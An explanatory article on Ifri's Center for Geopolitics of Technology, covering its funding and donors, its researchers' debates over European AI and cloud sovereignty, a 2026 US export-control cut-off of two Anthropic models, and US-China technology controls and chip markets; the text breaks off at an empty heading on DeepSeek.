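# Ifri's Center for Geopolitics of Technology and French thinking on AI power

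## What the Center is and the French ideas it works with

The Center for Geopolitics of Technology is a research unit of the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. Its researchers study how technologies such as AI, computer chips, cloud computing and satellites shift power between states, and between states and the companies that build the technology. Ifri launched it in autumn 2020 as a research programme with a "resolutely European approach", and later made it a Center. It has three in-house researchers and three associates. Ifri papers carry a notice that the opinions in them are the author's alone, so the Center has no official line on AI.

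### Ifri and its donors

Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri in 1979 and still chairs it. Ifri has about thirty research fellows in a dozen units, most of which cover a region or a field such as energy or defense. For most of its life Ifri was an association under the French law of 1901. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 70825*, the deputy Philippe Folliot urged the government to turn it into a foundation, a form he thought would attract more corporate donors. The government answered that gifts to Ifri already qualified for the tax advantages of patronage. Ifri nonetheless became a foundation of public utility, a French legal form for private non-profit bodies that serve a general interest, by a decree of 16 November 2022. Ifri said in its *Rapport d’activité 2022* (2024) that it made the change to consolidate its independence and permanence.

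Ifri's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) puts the private share of the institute's resources at more than 70 percent. Ifri also receives a state subsidy. Its website gives an older figure of 83 percent of an €8 million budget, from when it had just over 70 corporate donors. The average donor therefore gave less than €95,000, or a little over one percent of the budget. This average doesn't show how much donations varied. Ifri lists eight "grand donors" in a separate category, but the published list doesn't give amounts. By 2026, the institute had more than 90 partner companies and organizations, according to Ifri's *Center for Geopolitics of Technology*.

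Many of them have a stake in what the Center writes about. At the end of 2025 the list included Google, the telecom operator Orange, the IT services company Capgemini (a grand donor), the software maker Dassault Systèmes and the satellite operator Eutelsat. Amazon, Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral were not on it. From the defense industry, the list included Airbus, Thales, Safran, MBDA, Naval Group and two young military AI companies, Helsing and Comand AI (which joined in 2025). It also included French state bodies, including the space agency CNES, the computing institute Inria and the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security.

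Donors get access in return. On 5 February 2025, two days after publishing a study of global AI governance, the Center's director presented it to donors in a half-hour briefing. That October, the Center co-hosted a seminar on bringing new companies into defense AI. The industry speakers came from Safran, Helsing and Thales, all donors, and they appeared alongside the head of the defense ministry's AI agency.

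None of this proves that a donor has changed a conclusion, and on some subjects the donors' interests conflict. A rule that reserved public cloud contracts for European suppliers would hurt Google and could help Orange or Dassault Systèmes. The worry about donor influence is better founded for military AI, where nearly every donor with a stake would gain from more European spending. Ifri's internal safeguard is an ethics charter of December 2018, which requires the board to rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on the institute's independence. All three members of the ethics committee hold another role at Ifri, and the board includes the chairman of L'Oréal, one of the grand donors. Readers of the Center's papers are right to check who would profit from a recommendation, but they still have to judge the argument.

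### From a programme to a Center

Ifri was publishing on AI before it had a unit for the subject. In *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), a long paper for Ifri's security center, the former fighter pilot Jean-Christophe Noël argued that AI prolonged the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s, when sensors, networks and precision weapons changed how rich countries fought. He also argued that AI had become the main way to gain tactical superiority. The United States and China were ahead. Julien Nocetti turned from the battlefield to diplomacy in *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale* (2019). He expected differences in how quickly countries adopted AI to increase rivalry more than advances in the technology would, and he wanted the European Union to find its own way to govern AI, as it had with personal data.

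The programme opened in October 2020 under Alice Pannier, a political scientist who had taught at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. Ifri's notice *Geopolitics of technologies* (10 November 2020) described it as permanent. One of its first studies, by Clément Tonon, dealt with "GovTech", the use in public services of new digital tools and the companies behind them. Pannier's own work covered the underlying infrastructure of cloud services, computing power (the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models) and open-source software.

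Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde took over as director in February 2024, which shifted the focus of the Center's leadership from European industrial policy towards law and military affairs. She came from Ifri's security center, where she had worked on military technology and arms control. Her listed specialties are AI governance, international negotiations, the ethics and law of new technologies, and military AI. Her best-known study for the Center, on global AI governance, appeared a week before the international AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

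The other two in-house researchers are Mathilde Velliet and Paul Wohrer. Velliet follows American and Chinese technology policy, including export controls, which are government limits on what companies may supply to foreign countries or persons. Wohrer works on space powers and the space industry. Ifri's staff profile *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde* also lists three associates. Hugo Le Picard has written on European start-ups in generative AI. Nocetti, whom the Center shares with Ifri's Russia center, covers cybersecurity, information manipulation and Russian digital strategy. Benjamin Pajot's 2025 papers covered digital governance, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the financing of the AI boom, and the habit of offering technology as a solution to political problems.

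The research agenda has changed along with the staff. The programme began with four themes. An earlier version of its web page, also titled *Center for Geopolitics of Technology*, added space as a fifth. Six research areas have since replaced them. Ifri doesn't provide a table matching the old themes to the new areas, but they roughly correspond.

| Earlier theme | Closest research area in late 2026 |
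|---|---|
| Power: redistribution of power, military and dual-use innovation, international competition | Sino-American rivalry; emerging technological powers and new partnerships; civil-military dual use |
| Sovereignty: critical infrastructure, industrial policy, value chains | European technological sovereignty |
| Governance: ethics, law, relations between companies and states, GovTech | Governance and transnational challenges |
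| Society: work, health, climate, connectivity | No area of its own; climate and ageing now come under governance |
| Space (added after the launch) | Space |

The new headings name Europe, the United States and China, whereas those of 2020 were not specific to any country. The theme of power is now split into three areas. Ifri links the one on civil-military technology directly to the war in Ukraine, and its description of the Sino-American area refers to the "weaponization of interdependencies", meaning the use of another country's reliance on one's goods or networks to put pressure on it. The theme of society has been reduced the most, and the future of work, a separate topic at the launch, no longer appears.

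The Center's list of research topics is a poor guide to what it publishes, though. Four of the eleven papers that Ifri credits to the Center for 2025 concern space. Of the three in-house researchers, only Wohrer lists European technology policy as a specialty, and only for space, so since Pannier's departure the Center has relied on associates such as Le Picard to cover European technology policy, the first topic on its list.

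### The French background

The Center uses a vocabulary that predates it. Jean-Pierre Maulny (2024), deputy director of IRIS, another Paris think tank on international affairs, puts an autonomous foreign policy first among three pillars of French strategic culture. Pannier (2022) covers the industrial side of that tradition in *Critical Technologies and Industrial Capabilities*, a paper for a European network of defense researchers that IRIS coordinates. She recounts that French governments have long followed strategic industries closely. Some of these industries served defense and the nuclear deterrent directly, while governments saw others as supporting national independence more broadly. The state backed such companies, funded research and shielded them from foreign takeovers.

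"Critical technologies" is the newer term for technologies that a government treats as vital to security or prosperity, such as chips, cloud computing and AI. The label reflects a government's decision rather than any technical property, and the list tends to grow. Pannier notes that French strategies and investment plans have widened to include emerging and green technologies. She also points to a gap between doctrine and practice, as the French government still relies largely on foreign suppliers, most of them from outside Europe, in cloud computing and other digital fields. In Brussels, France has promoted a larger EU role in both defense and civilian technology. The label also affects research, and Pannier's *Balancing Security and Openness for Critical Technologies* deals with how to protect sensitive research and choose foreign partners for it.

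Funding a long list of technologies is expensive. The Belfer Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, describes France 2030 as a €54 billion plan to catch up on critical technologies. It calls the plan a good starting point and recommends enlarging it and extending it beyond 2030. It also notes that France has no global big tech company whose investments could make up for the shortage of venture capital. Even in nuclear power, long a field of French independence, the Institut Jacques Delors (2025) finds that investment in small modular reactors is too low and too scattered to create a competitive industry. If the state cannot fund a lead in reactors, where France already has strengths, a lead in every layer of AI is much less likely.

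Two official reports brought AI into this tradition. In March 2018 the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani gave the prime minister *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, whose subtitle called for a national and European strategy. According to Noël, the report made defense one of four strategic sectors in which France and Europe had to invest to keep their rank. Jean-Yves Le Drian, then defense minister, had already called AI an element of national sovereignty in February 2017. Two weeks before the Villani report came out, Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, announced about fifty more specialists for military AI and a gradual rise in its funding to €100 million a year.

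The second report dates from March 2024, after ChatGPT had made generative AI a mass product. A government-appointed AI Commission, co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot, published *IA : notre ambition pour la France*. The commission made 25 recommendations and asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Bouverot later prepared the AI Action Summit as the president's special envoy. By then, anyone in France arguing about sovereignty also had to explain who would pay for computing power.

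### What technological sovereignty can mean

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to use and govern key technologies without another power being able to cut off its access or dictate terms. This definition leaves open what a country must have to qualify as sovereign, so people who support technological sovereignty can want quite different policies.

One answer is ownership, meaning that French or European companies should design, make and own the technology. This includes protection against foreign takeovers and the wish for a European rival to Google. Another is control, which allows a foreign company to supply the technology so long as the state can decide who runs it, where the data are stored, which courts have authority over them and who holds the encryption keys. The most modest is replaceability, which allows a country to buy from anyone if it could switch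 to another supplier before a cut-off did serious damage.

A ministry that keeps its files on an American cloud service fails the standard of ownership. It may meet the standard of control if a French operator runs the service under French law and only the ministry can decrypt the files, though a halt to software updates from the United States would still cause problems. The service is replaceable only if the ministry can move its files and programs to another provider within weeks, which depends on open standards and on another provider having spare capacity. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are harder to judge by these standards. A European user of a Chinese or American open-weight model owns none of its design, but the developer cannot take back a copy already running on the user's machines and can only withhold the next version.

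Ownership is the most expensive of these and does not guarantee the others. A French-owned data center still depends on the US government if it needs American chips, because their export could be restricted. Replaceability is cheaper, but it requires a second supplier and works only if the same government cannot cut off both.

The Center's description of European technological sovereignty covers all of these ideas. It includes supporting innovation and competitiveness across Europe's technology sectors, which leans towards ownership, and managing external dependencies and making value chains resilient, which is closer to control and replaceability. The Center also aims to identify the conditions for "credible digital and industrial sovereignty". Other French institutes work with similar terms. The programme of IRIS's *Observatoire géopolitique du numérique et des technologies émergentes*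 (2025) covers power relations between states and digital multinationals, the new dependencies that technologies create, and the sociology of how people use those technologies.

One recurring dispute in the Center's work on AI is over how Europe should deal with its dependence on American technology: whether to build its own AI capacity, and how much, or to make the dependence less dangerous. Behind this dispute is the choice between ownership and cheaper kinds of sovereignty. Another is over how the rivalry between the United States and China affects the balance of power, and whether it leaves other countries room to act independently.

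The last is about how seriously to take warnings that advanced AI could cause harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction. The Center inherited a position on this too. Noël drew on the French philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, in whose view certain companies and media favor talk of humanity's end because it pushes aside more pressing debates about AI while profitable products go ahead. Two years later, Noël reviewed *Human Compatible* for Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère*. The book, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about how to keep advanced AI under human control.

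## Should Europe build its own AI capacity or manage its dependence?

Two of the Center's researchers have given different answers to this question. Alice Pannier, its first director, published three studies in 2021 and 2022 on technologies that Europe gets largely from American companies, and she favored public investment in European alternatives. Hugo Le Picard, an associate, wrote in April 2025 that total independence was an illusion and that Europe should build AI businesses on top of American technology. But Pannier didn't call for self-sufficiency, and Le Picard wants Europe to back the French AI company Mistral. They differ over which parts of the industry Europe should try to win. The choice depends heavily on how likely Washington is to cut Europe off, as it did for two AI models in June 2026.

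### Pannier's case for European capacity

Pannier (2021), in *The Changing Landscape of European Cloud Computing*, reported that non-European companies hosted 80 percent of European data. This is a political weakness because American cloud companies must obey American law even when their servers are in Europe. Those laws include the CLOUD Act of 2018, which sets out how authorities can request data from the companies, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Storing data in Europe is therefore not enough to protect it, as another Ifri paper points out. US export controls, sanctions and executive orders can also override a provider's contract with a European customer, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one*.

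For Pannier, sovereignty over data required at least storing and processing it in Europe under European law, and giving customers a real choice of suppliers. Gaia-X, a European project launched in 2020, was meant to help with both. Musiani's *Gaia-X* describes it as an ecosystem of connected nodes that use open standards. The project disappointed those who wanted a European rival to Amazon. Franck (2023), a critic of the project, wrote that it was by then obvious that Gaia-X would not supply a cloud, and that some European providers had left discouraged. American companies held two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to the EU's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025).

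In 2026 the European Commission proposed that national governments assess the sovereignty risks of public cloud services against common EU criteria. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* explains that foreign providers could still qualify at the third level of assurance if their home country had adequate data protection and its authorities could not use control over the provider to get unlawful access to data.

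Pannier's second study, *Strategic Calculation* (October 2021), covered supercomputers and quantum computers. In a shorter version, *Europe's Quest for Technological Power* (2022), she cited a 2018 estimate that Europe accounted for a third of world demand for supercomputing while European centers supplied 5 percent of the capacity. The only European maker of supercomputers, the French company Atos, bought its processors from the American companies AMD, Intel and Nvidia.

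She saw two risks in this. A foreign government can refuse to export the processors, and foreign buyers can take over the few European companies in the field. France had experienced both during the Cold War. The United States barred exports of advanced computers to France, fearing that the Soviets would get them, and General Electric took over the French computer maker Bull in 1964. In 2019 the military head of the CEA, the atomic energy commission that oversees the French nuclear deterrent, still wanted a European processor so that nobody could deny France the chips.

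The remedy was to pool money through EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies that buys supercomputers and funds research. A related project set out to design a European processor, Rhea, through the French start-up SiPearl. Pannier acknowledged that Rhea relied largely on a design by the British company ARM and would most likely be made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

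She also described a dispute in which Europe had to choose between performance and autonomy. Two bidders competed to supply a new EuroHPC machine for Barcelona. IBM and the Chinese company Lenovo together offered a more powerful computer at a better price, while Atos had more of its supply chain in Europe. EuroHPC's advisory board recommended Atos. France agreed, Spain objected, and the dispute reached Emmanuel Macron and the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. In May 2021 EuroHPC canceled the tender, citing changes in requirements since the pandemic.

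Progress has been slower than planned. EuroHPC hoped to have two exascale machines, each capable of a billion billion operations per second, by 2023. In February 2025 the second, Alice Recoque, was still at the planning stage, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Closed Door or New Opportunity* (2025). Pannier thought Europe had a better chance in quantum computing because nobody dominated the field yet. She expected the French start-up Pasqal to deliver machines to French and German research centers in early 2023. They were inaugurated in November 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Europe Inaugurates Jade & Ruby Quantum Processors for HPC Integration* (2025). The argument over procurement has also resumed. Maddyness' *Macron announces an additional €1 billion for the quantum sector* (2026) reports that Macron wants EuroHPC contracts to require European added value and is seeking German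 and Dutch support.

The third study, *Software Power* (Pannier, 2022), was about open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. It cited estimates that 80 to 96 percent of the code in software on the market is open source. American companies and foundations run much of the system around this code, though in principle it has no nationality. Of the twenty companies that contributed most to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers share code, fifteen were American and two European. Whoever runs the platform can shut people out, as GitHub did when it suspended the accounts of Russian programmers whose employers were under sanctions over the war in Ukraine.

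Pannier thought open source was still safer for Europe than closed foreign software, provided that Europeans paid to maintain it and had a say in how it developed. France convened a working group of nineteen member states, which proposed a European foundation for this purpose, but she thought it unlikely to be created soon. Industry has since taken up a version of the idea. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Can open source secure Europe's digital infrastructure?* describes eleven carmakers and suppliers developing shared vehicle software.

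One of Pannier's examples was BLOOM, an open language model that could write in 46 languages. A thousand volunteer researchers released it in 2022 with money from the French government and the AI platform Hugging Face. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer that, as Pannier noted in her work on computing, was made by an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

### Le Picard's case for using American technology

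*European Startups and Generative AI* (Le Picard, 2025) describes an even deeper dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68 percent of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia sold 90 percent of the graphics processors that AI runs on. Apple's and Google's app stores controlled 95 percent of app distribution outside China. A European start-up therefore needs American companies to train its product, run it and sell it. Le Picard co-founded one such start-up, the image-generation company Clone, so his advice would help businesses like his own.

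His argument follows the value chain, the series of steps that turns chips into a useful product. The chain begins with infrastructure, meaning chips and data centers. The second step is foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The third is development tools, which let programmers adapt, test and monitor those models. The last is applications for a particular industry, such as an assistant for lawyers.

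Infrastructure and foundation models take more capital than Europe has been able to raise. Le Picard cites the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from about $100 million in late 2024 to between $5 billion and $10 billion as early as 2025 or 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI and data centers in 2025. Pannier puts the EU share of EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 at €3.1 billion. Even if national governments matched it in full, the total would be less than €1 billion a year.

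Tools and applications need less money and more knowledge of the customer. Le Picard thinks this suits Europe, which has strong car, aerospace and biotechnology industries and companies used to strict regulation. He gives the example of Jimini, a French legal start-up. It could grow without competing directly with the American start-up Harvey, which had raised $200 million, because French law works so differently from American law.

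Le Picard also expects the American giants to help European start-ups unintentionally. None can risk spending less on AI while its rivals spend more, so they compete for customers with low prices and free computing time. He thinks the start-ups should use these offers, develop their products at home, where engineers cost less, and sell them in the United States. Trying to give every country its own model would mostly enrich Nvidia, which expected nearly $10 billion in 2024 from sales to countries pursuing that goal. Le Picard would make Mistral the one European champion and put the rest of the effort into getting companies to use AI.

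In a discussion of Europe's future, Le Picard values the economic gain at stake at one and a half times France's GDP every year, but that figure is for the whole world. It comes from a *Foreign Affairs* article by James Manyika and Michael Spence, who thought generative AI could add up to $4 trillion a year to the global economy. The EU produces roughly a sixth of world output, so its proportional share would be about $670 billion a year, or a quarter of France's GDP. This is the gain from using AI at all. The choice between American and European models affects only the part of it that Europe would lose by using weaker models.

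Le Picard is persuasive on adoption, because a hospital or factory can benefit from AI whoever made it. His claim that most of the economic value lies in tools and applications is less persuasive. If he means profit, his own figures suggest the opposite. Nvidia's market value rose from less than $100 billion to over $3 trillion in a few years, while PhotoRoom, one of his French success stories, was worth €500 million. Cheap access may not last. He acknowledges that the tech giants offer free computing time to create long-term dependence, and that switching providers is difficult and expensive.

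Backing a champion has a similar problem. In *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns*, Armangau (2025) reported a finding by the Dutch non-profit SOMO that public support for European AI start-ups could strengthen Microsoft and Amazon. A subsidy does little for European capacity if the start-up spends it on an American cloud service.

### The electricity bill

Pannier noted that money, more than technology, kept France from running an exascale machine. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used up to €40 million of electricity a year, and France's supercomputing budget would have paid for half of that. AI has since made electricity a much bigger part of the cost of building capacity, and one of the Center's estimates now looks too low.

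In February 2025 Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, the Center's current director, and Adrien Buffard put AI's share of data-center electricity at 10 percent and expected it to reach about 20 percent by 2030, according to the summary on Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. That added AI use, about 386 terawatt-hours, would alone be nearly 39 percent of the 2030 total. If AI already used a tenth of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, its share in 2030 would be about 43 percent, about twice what de Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard expected.

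The two estimates may not count the same thing, since an "AI facility" can also do ordinary computing, whereas the Center was estimating the electricity that AI work uses. Even so, the definitions would have to differ greatly to explain a factor of two. Anyone who wants Europe to build its own computing power should plan for more electricity than the 2025 study implied.

### The cut-off of June 2026

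On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to organizations it had vetted. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nachez (2026), in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a large language model. Earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

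Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the reason. According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company's own tests found only "minor vulnerabilities" that were already known. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused. Europe was apparently not the target, but it lost access anyway.

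In France, the order strengthened the case for building European AI capacity. Mathilde Velliet, the Center's specialist on American technology policy, told Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies* that the order "materializes a risk that had been on everyone’s mind" outside the United States. She expected Mistral, as Europe's only large developer of AI models, to gain in the long run. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*, published on 15 June 2026, said the "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis. The council wanted France and Europe to develop frontier models, recruit engineers from abroad and secure computing power that would not go only to American companies.

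The next day, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt an AI model built on Mistral's technology (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). He added that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. Politicians from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left to Jordan Bardella on the far right also called for less dependence on the United States.

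Access was still off on 15 June but had been restored by 17 September, when the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) mentioned its return in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*. The interruption therefore lasted between three days and fourteen weeks. It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the flaw to the US government's satisfaction or the government changed its position. This matters to European customers because a technical fix would make a repeat easier to avoid.

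Bradford's essay in the Paris-based review *Le Grand Continent* argues that Europe should be selective. She rejects total technological sovereignty, which she too calls an illusion, as well as accepting the status of a vassal. In her view, the order showed how severely dependence on leading American AI harms Europe and was further proof that the United States is not a reliable ally.

The order proved that Washington can cut Europe off, but it is weaker evidence of how much a cut-off would hurt. Europeans had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time for many companies to have built much on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The order also hurt American users, which gave Washington a reason to end it. A future order could be worse for Europe if it covered older models too, or if AI companies could by then sort their customers by nationality.

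### How much is independence worth?

The choice between the two positions depends on whether the risk of a cut-off outweighs the loss from using weaker models. A made-up example shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose a company gains €1 million a year from the best American model and would gain only €800,000 from a European one. Switching would cost it €200,000 a year. A three-month cut-off from the American model would cost it €250,000 in lost gains and €250,000 in disruption. The company should switch only if it thinks the chance of such a cut-off is above 40 percent a year. For a hospital network with the same gains but €5 million of disruption, the threshold falls to about 4 percent.

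A cheaper choice for many users is to work with the American model and keep a European one ready. If this costs the company €20,000 a year and makes the changeover smooth, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of a cut-off passes 4 or 5 percent. This approach treats sovereignty as the ability to replace a supplier, and it comes close to Nachez's advice to ask which critical uses could survive an interruption. An intelligence service has more reason to switch completely, since it also has to worry about who can see its data.

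How much anyone gives up by switching to Mistral depends on how far its models are behind. The Next Web reported that in late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones, so Large 4 is at least some months behind too, and probably more. That may hardly matter for summarizing documents or answering routine questions, but it matters much more in cyber defense, where an attacker may have the better model. A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could fall back on a slightly older American model, whereas one that relies only on Mistral always accepts at least a similar gap.

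A backup also has to exist before anyone needs it, and customers who use Mistral only in an emergency won't pay for its next model. That is the best argument for the French government's decision to become a regular customer. Buying regularly from Mistral is a much narrower policy than trying to match American companies at every step from chips to applications, and both Pannier and Le Picard could support it.

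It would still leave Europe dependent on American chips. Users could keep running Large 4 after a cut-off, but Mistral would need more processors to train new models and serve many more users.

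## What does the rivalry between the United States and China change?

After the Cold War, Washington used export controls mainly to stop weapons from spreading. It now also uses them to keep China behind in technology, and it presses its allies to do the same. Mathilde Velliet has traced this shift for the Center. Others have written about what the rivalry means for European chipmakers, for Chinese AI companies that are short of chips, and for armies that rely on technology companies. They make a good case that American policy has changed, but it is less clear that private companies have gained some of the power of states.

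### From stopping weapons to keeping a lead

In *Convaincre et contraindre*, Velliet (2022) wrote that American policy aims to "run faster" than China and to "slow down the adversary". Running faster means funding research and getting new technology into the armed forces. Slowing China down means using export and import controls, sanctions and other barriers. She found that Joe Biden changed Donald Trump's methods more than his aims, because leaders in both parties saw Chinese technology as a threat to American supremacy.

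Her article *From nonproliferation to strategic competition* (January 2025) draws on legal texts, speeches and interviews with the people who made the policy. It attributes the change to a new view of how the economy relates to security. Officials deciding on a sale used to ask whether the product would help someone build a weapon. They can now also refuse a sale because it would help China catch up. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the United States lists "strategic technology leadership" among the purposes of its controls.

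The restrictions spread from goods to investment. *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology* (Velliet, 2023) begins with two laws that Congress passed in August 2018. One tightened export controls on new technologies, and the other strengthened the government committee that can block foreign takeovers of American companies. Senator John Cornyn had wanted the same committee to review American investment in China, but industry and members of both parties objected.

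In November 2020 Trump barred Americans from trading the shares of companies that the Pentagon had listed as tied to the Chinese military. The phone maker Xiaomi sued and won because the court found the Pentagon's evidence too weak. Biden moved the list to the Treasury in June 2021 to avoid more court defeats, and it grew to almost 70 entities. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 offered $39 billion in subsidies and required companies that took the money to limit new chip factories in China.

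Biden's order of 9 August 2023 covered investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and certain kinds of AI, such as systems for military use or mass surveillance. The Treasury's proposed rules would require investors to report a deal or drop it, depending on the technology. They would cover takeovers, venture capital and joint ventures, but not shares bought on a stock exchange. Officials worried less about the money than about the advice, contacts and reputation that American investors bring, which export controls don't cover. Velliet warned that the broad definition of a "U.S. person" could include a European company with an American branch.

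American export controls already affect allies. American law can cover goods made abroad with American parts or technology, and Washington has also used diplomacy to limit sales by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Velliet points out that these controls cost allies more than earlier American embargoes on the Soviet Union or Iran did, because China is one of their main trading partners.

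The historians Krige and Daniels (2023) agree that Biden's controls were a major change of policy, but they argue that the thinking behind them was old. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, published by Phenomenal World, recounts from their book how the United States used controls to stay ahead of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Their argument is compatible with that of Velliet, who compares current policy with the years after the Cold War and traces American worries about investment in China back to the 1980s. It suggests that the decades devoted to nonproliferation were the exception.

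The policy has changed again under Trump. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes how the controls became part of trade negotiations with Beijing. Allies have less reason to give up sales to China for the sake of security if Washington may trade the same controls away. SIPRI also warns that controls aimed at one country weaken the international agreements against weapons of mass destruction, which rest on rules that don't single out any country.

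### How much American money matters

In *Funding A Rival* (July 2024), Velliet tried to measure what the investment rules could achieve. She used two commercial databases to count investments in Chinese AI, chips, biotechnology and quantum technology between 2003 and 2023. Chinese investors made more than three-quarters of the deals in each sector, and Americans about 7 percent. Only 12 percent of funding rounds included any American or European investor.

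The European share was tiny. Germans made 49 investments in twenty years and the French made 36, of which about two-thirds were by one Paris firm, Cathay Capital. Velliet found only three Western investments in quantum technology, which fits an American official's remark that quantum's inclusion in the rules was "mainly symbolic". She concluded that restrictions could have only a limited effect on Chinese technology.

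Her figures probably understate the American role. She assigned investors to the country of their headquarters, so Sequoia Capital China counts as Chinese, although an American firm founded it and Americans make up about half of its investors. She also counted deals rather than dollars, because companies often keep the sums secret, and Americans took part in many of the largest rounds. At least twelve Chinese AI and chip companies now under American sanctions had received American money. Most of it came before the sanctions, but two American investors backed the facial recognition company SenseTime in 2020, a year after the United States put it on a sanctions list.

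Even so, her conclusion is convincing. China had plenty of its own money, and the American share of funding rounds was already falling. Advanced chips are much harder for China to replace than American money. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of lessons from Cold War controls, cites observers who found that the recent controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and limited their output of usable chips.

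### Chinese chips and European chipmakers

Arrian Ebrahimi, who writes a newsletter on chip policy, wrote two papers for the Center in 2024. One of them, *Groundbreaking Chip Sovereignty* (Ebrahimi, 2024), examines the EU Chips Act of 2023. The act helps start-ups get design software, facilities and capital. It lets governments subsidize factories that are the first of their kind in Europe, and it allows the EU to buy chips in a crisis and put European customers first. The European Commission wanted to raise Europe's share of world chip production from 9 percent to 20 percent by 2030.

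The target did not specify which chips Europe should make. Making the most advanced ones would require foreign companies such as Intel, while European carmakers and other manufacturers mostly need the older types that NXP, Infineon and STMicroelectronics already produce. Ebrahimi would give most of the money to European companies. His model is Leti, a French public laboratory that keeps its patents in France and licenses them on better terms to European companies than to others.

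The act has had disappointing results. Insisa (2026) reports that EU auditors found the existing tools ineffective. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* attributes the poor results to too little money and poor coordination, and recommends that the planned second act build on what Europe does well instead of copying the whole industry. Ebrahimi's advice is similar, but it also steers public money towards older chips, where Chinese competition is growing fastest.

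His other paper is about that competition. *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (Ebrahimi, 2024) argues that China is "decoupling from, not flooding" the world market for mature-node chips, which are made with older manufacturing processes and go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. China's share of sales by SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, rose from 47 percent in 2017 to just over 80 percent in 2023. Western governments fear that subsidized Chinese factories will flood the market, as happened with solar panels.

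In Ebrahimi's account, Chinese competition hurts European chipmakers even if no Chinese chips enter Europe. Suppose a European company sells 70 chips in Europe and 30 in China, at €1 each. Chinese suppliers take its customers in China, and it can sell those 30 chips in Europe only by cutting the price of all 100 to 90 cents. Its revenue falls by a tenth. A tariff on Chinese chips wouldn't help. Ebrahimi suggests that measures against finished products containing them might, though he says this needs more study.

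The historian Chris Miller sees a more direct threat. In CSIS's *China’s Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, Andreas Schumacher cites Miller's finding that China had a third of the world's chip-factory capacity under construction. An industry executive told Schumacher that some Chinese chips cost up to 30 percent less than Western ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's mature chips to make up 28% of world production, creating oversupply* reported a forecast that China's share of the mature chip market would reach 39 percent by 2027.

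SMIC's sales are weak evidence against a flood of Chinese chips. A company that tripled its output could export more chips even as exports fell from half to a fifth of its sales. Schumacher also explains that chips sold in China may not stay there, because manufacturers put them into products for export. A Chinese appliance sold in Paris can bring chips into Europe that SMIC counts as domestic sales. Ebrahimi adds that Chinese chipmakers invest too little in factories to cause a flood. But he puts this spending at 8 percent of revenue in one place and 12 percent in another, and Miller's figure supports the opposite conclusion.

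Ebrahimi's point about lost customers has held up better. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Securing European Chip R&D as Chinese Competition Intensifies* (2025) found that European chipmakers were losing access to Chinese customers while demand at home weakened, which put their research spending at risk. KrASIA's *Global tech industry braces for "China shock" in mature chips* reports that some foreign chipmakers have turned to Chinese factories to make chips for the Chinese market because it is cheaper. This may help them keep their Chinese customers, but it moves the manufacturing to China.

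Miller and Ebrahimi both expect European chipmakers to lose money, but they differ over whether European industry will come to depend on Chinese chips. If it will, Europe needs rules on where critical industries buy their chips. Otherwise, support for research may be enough. The GLOBSEC US Foundation recommends that support, partly because EU governments disagree about trade measures.

### DeepSeek and the race for computing power

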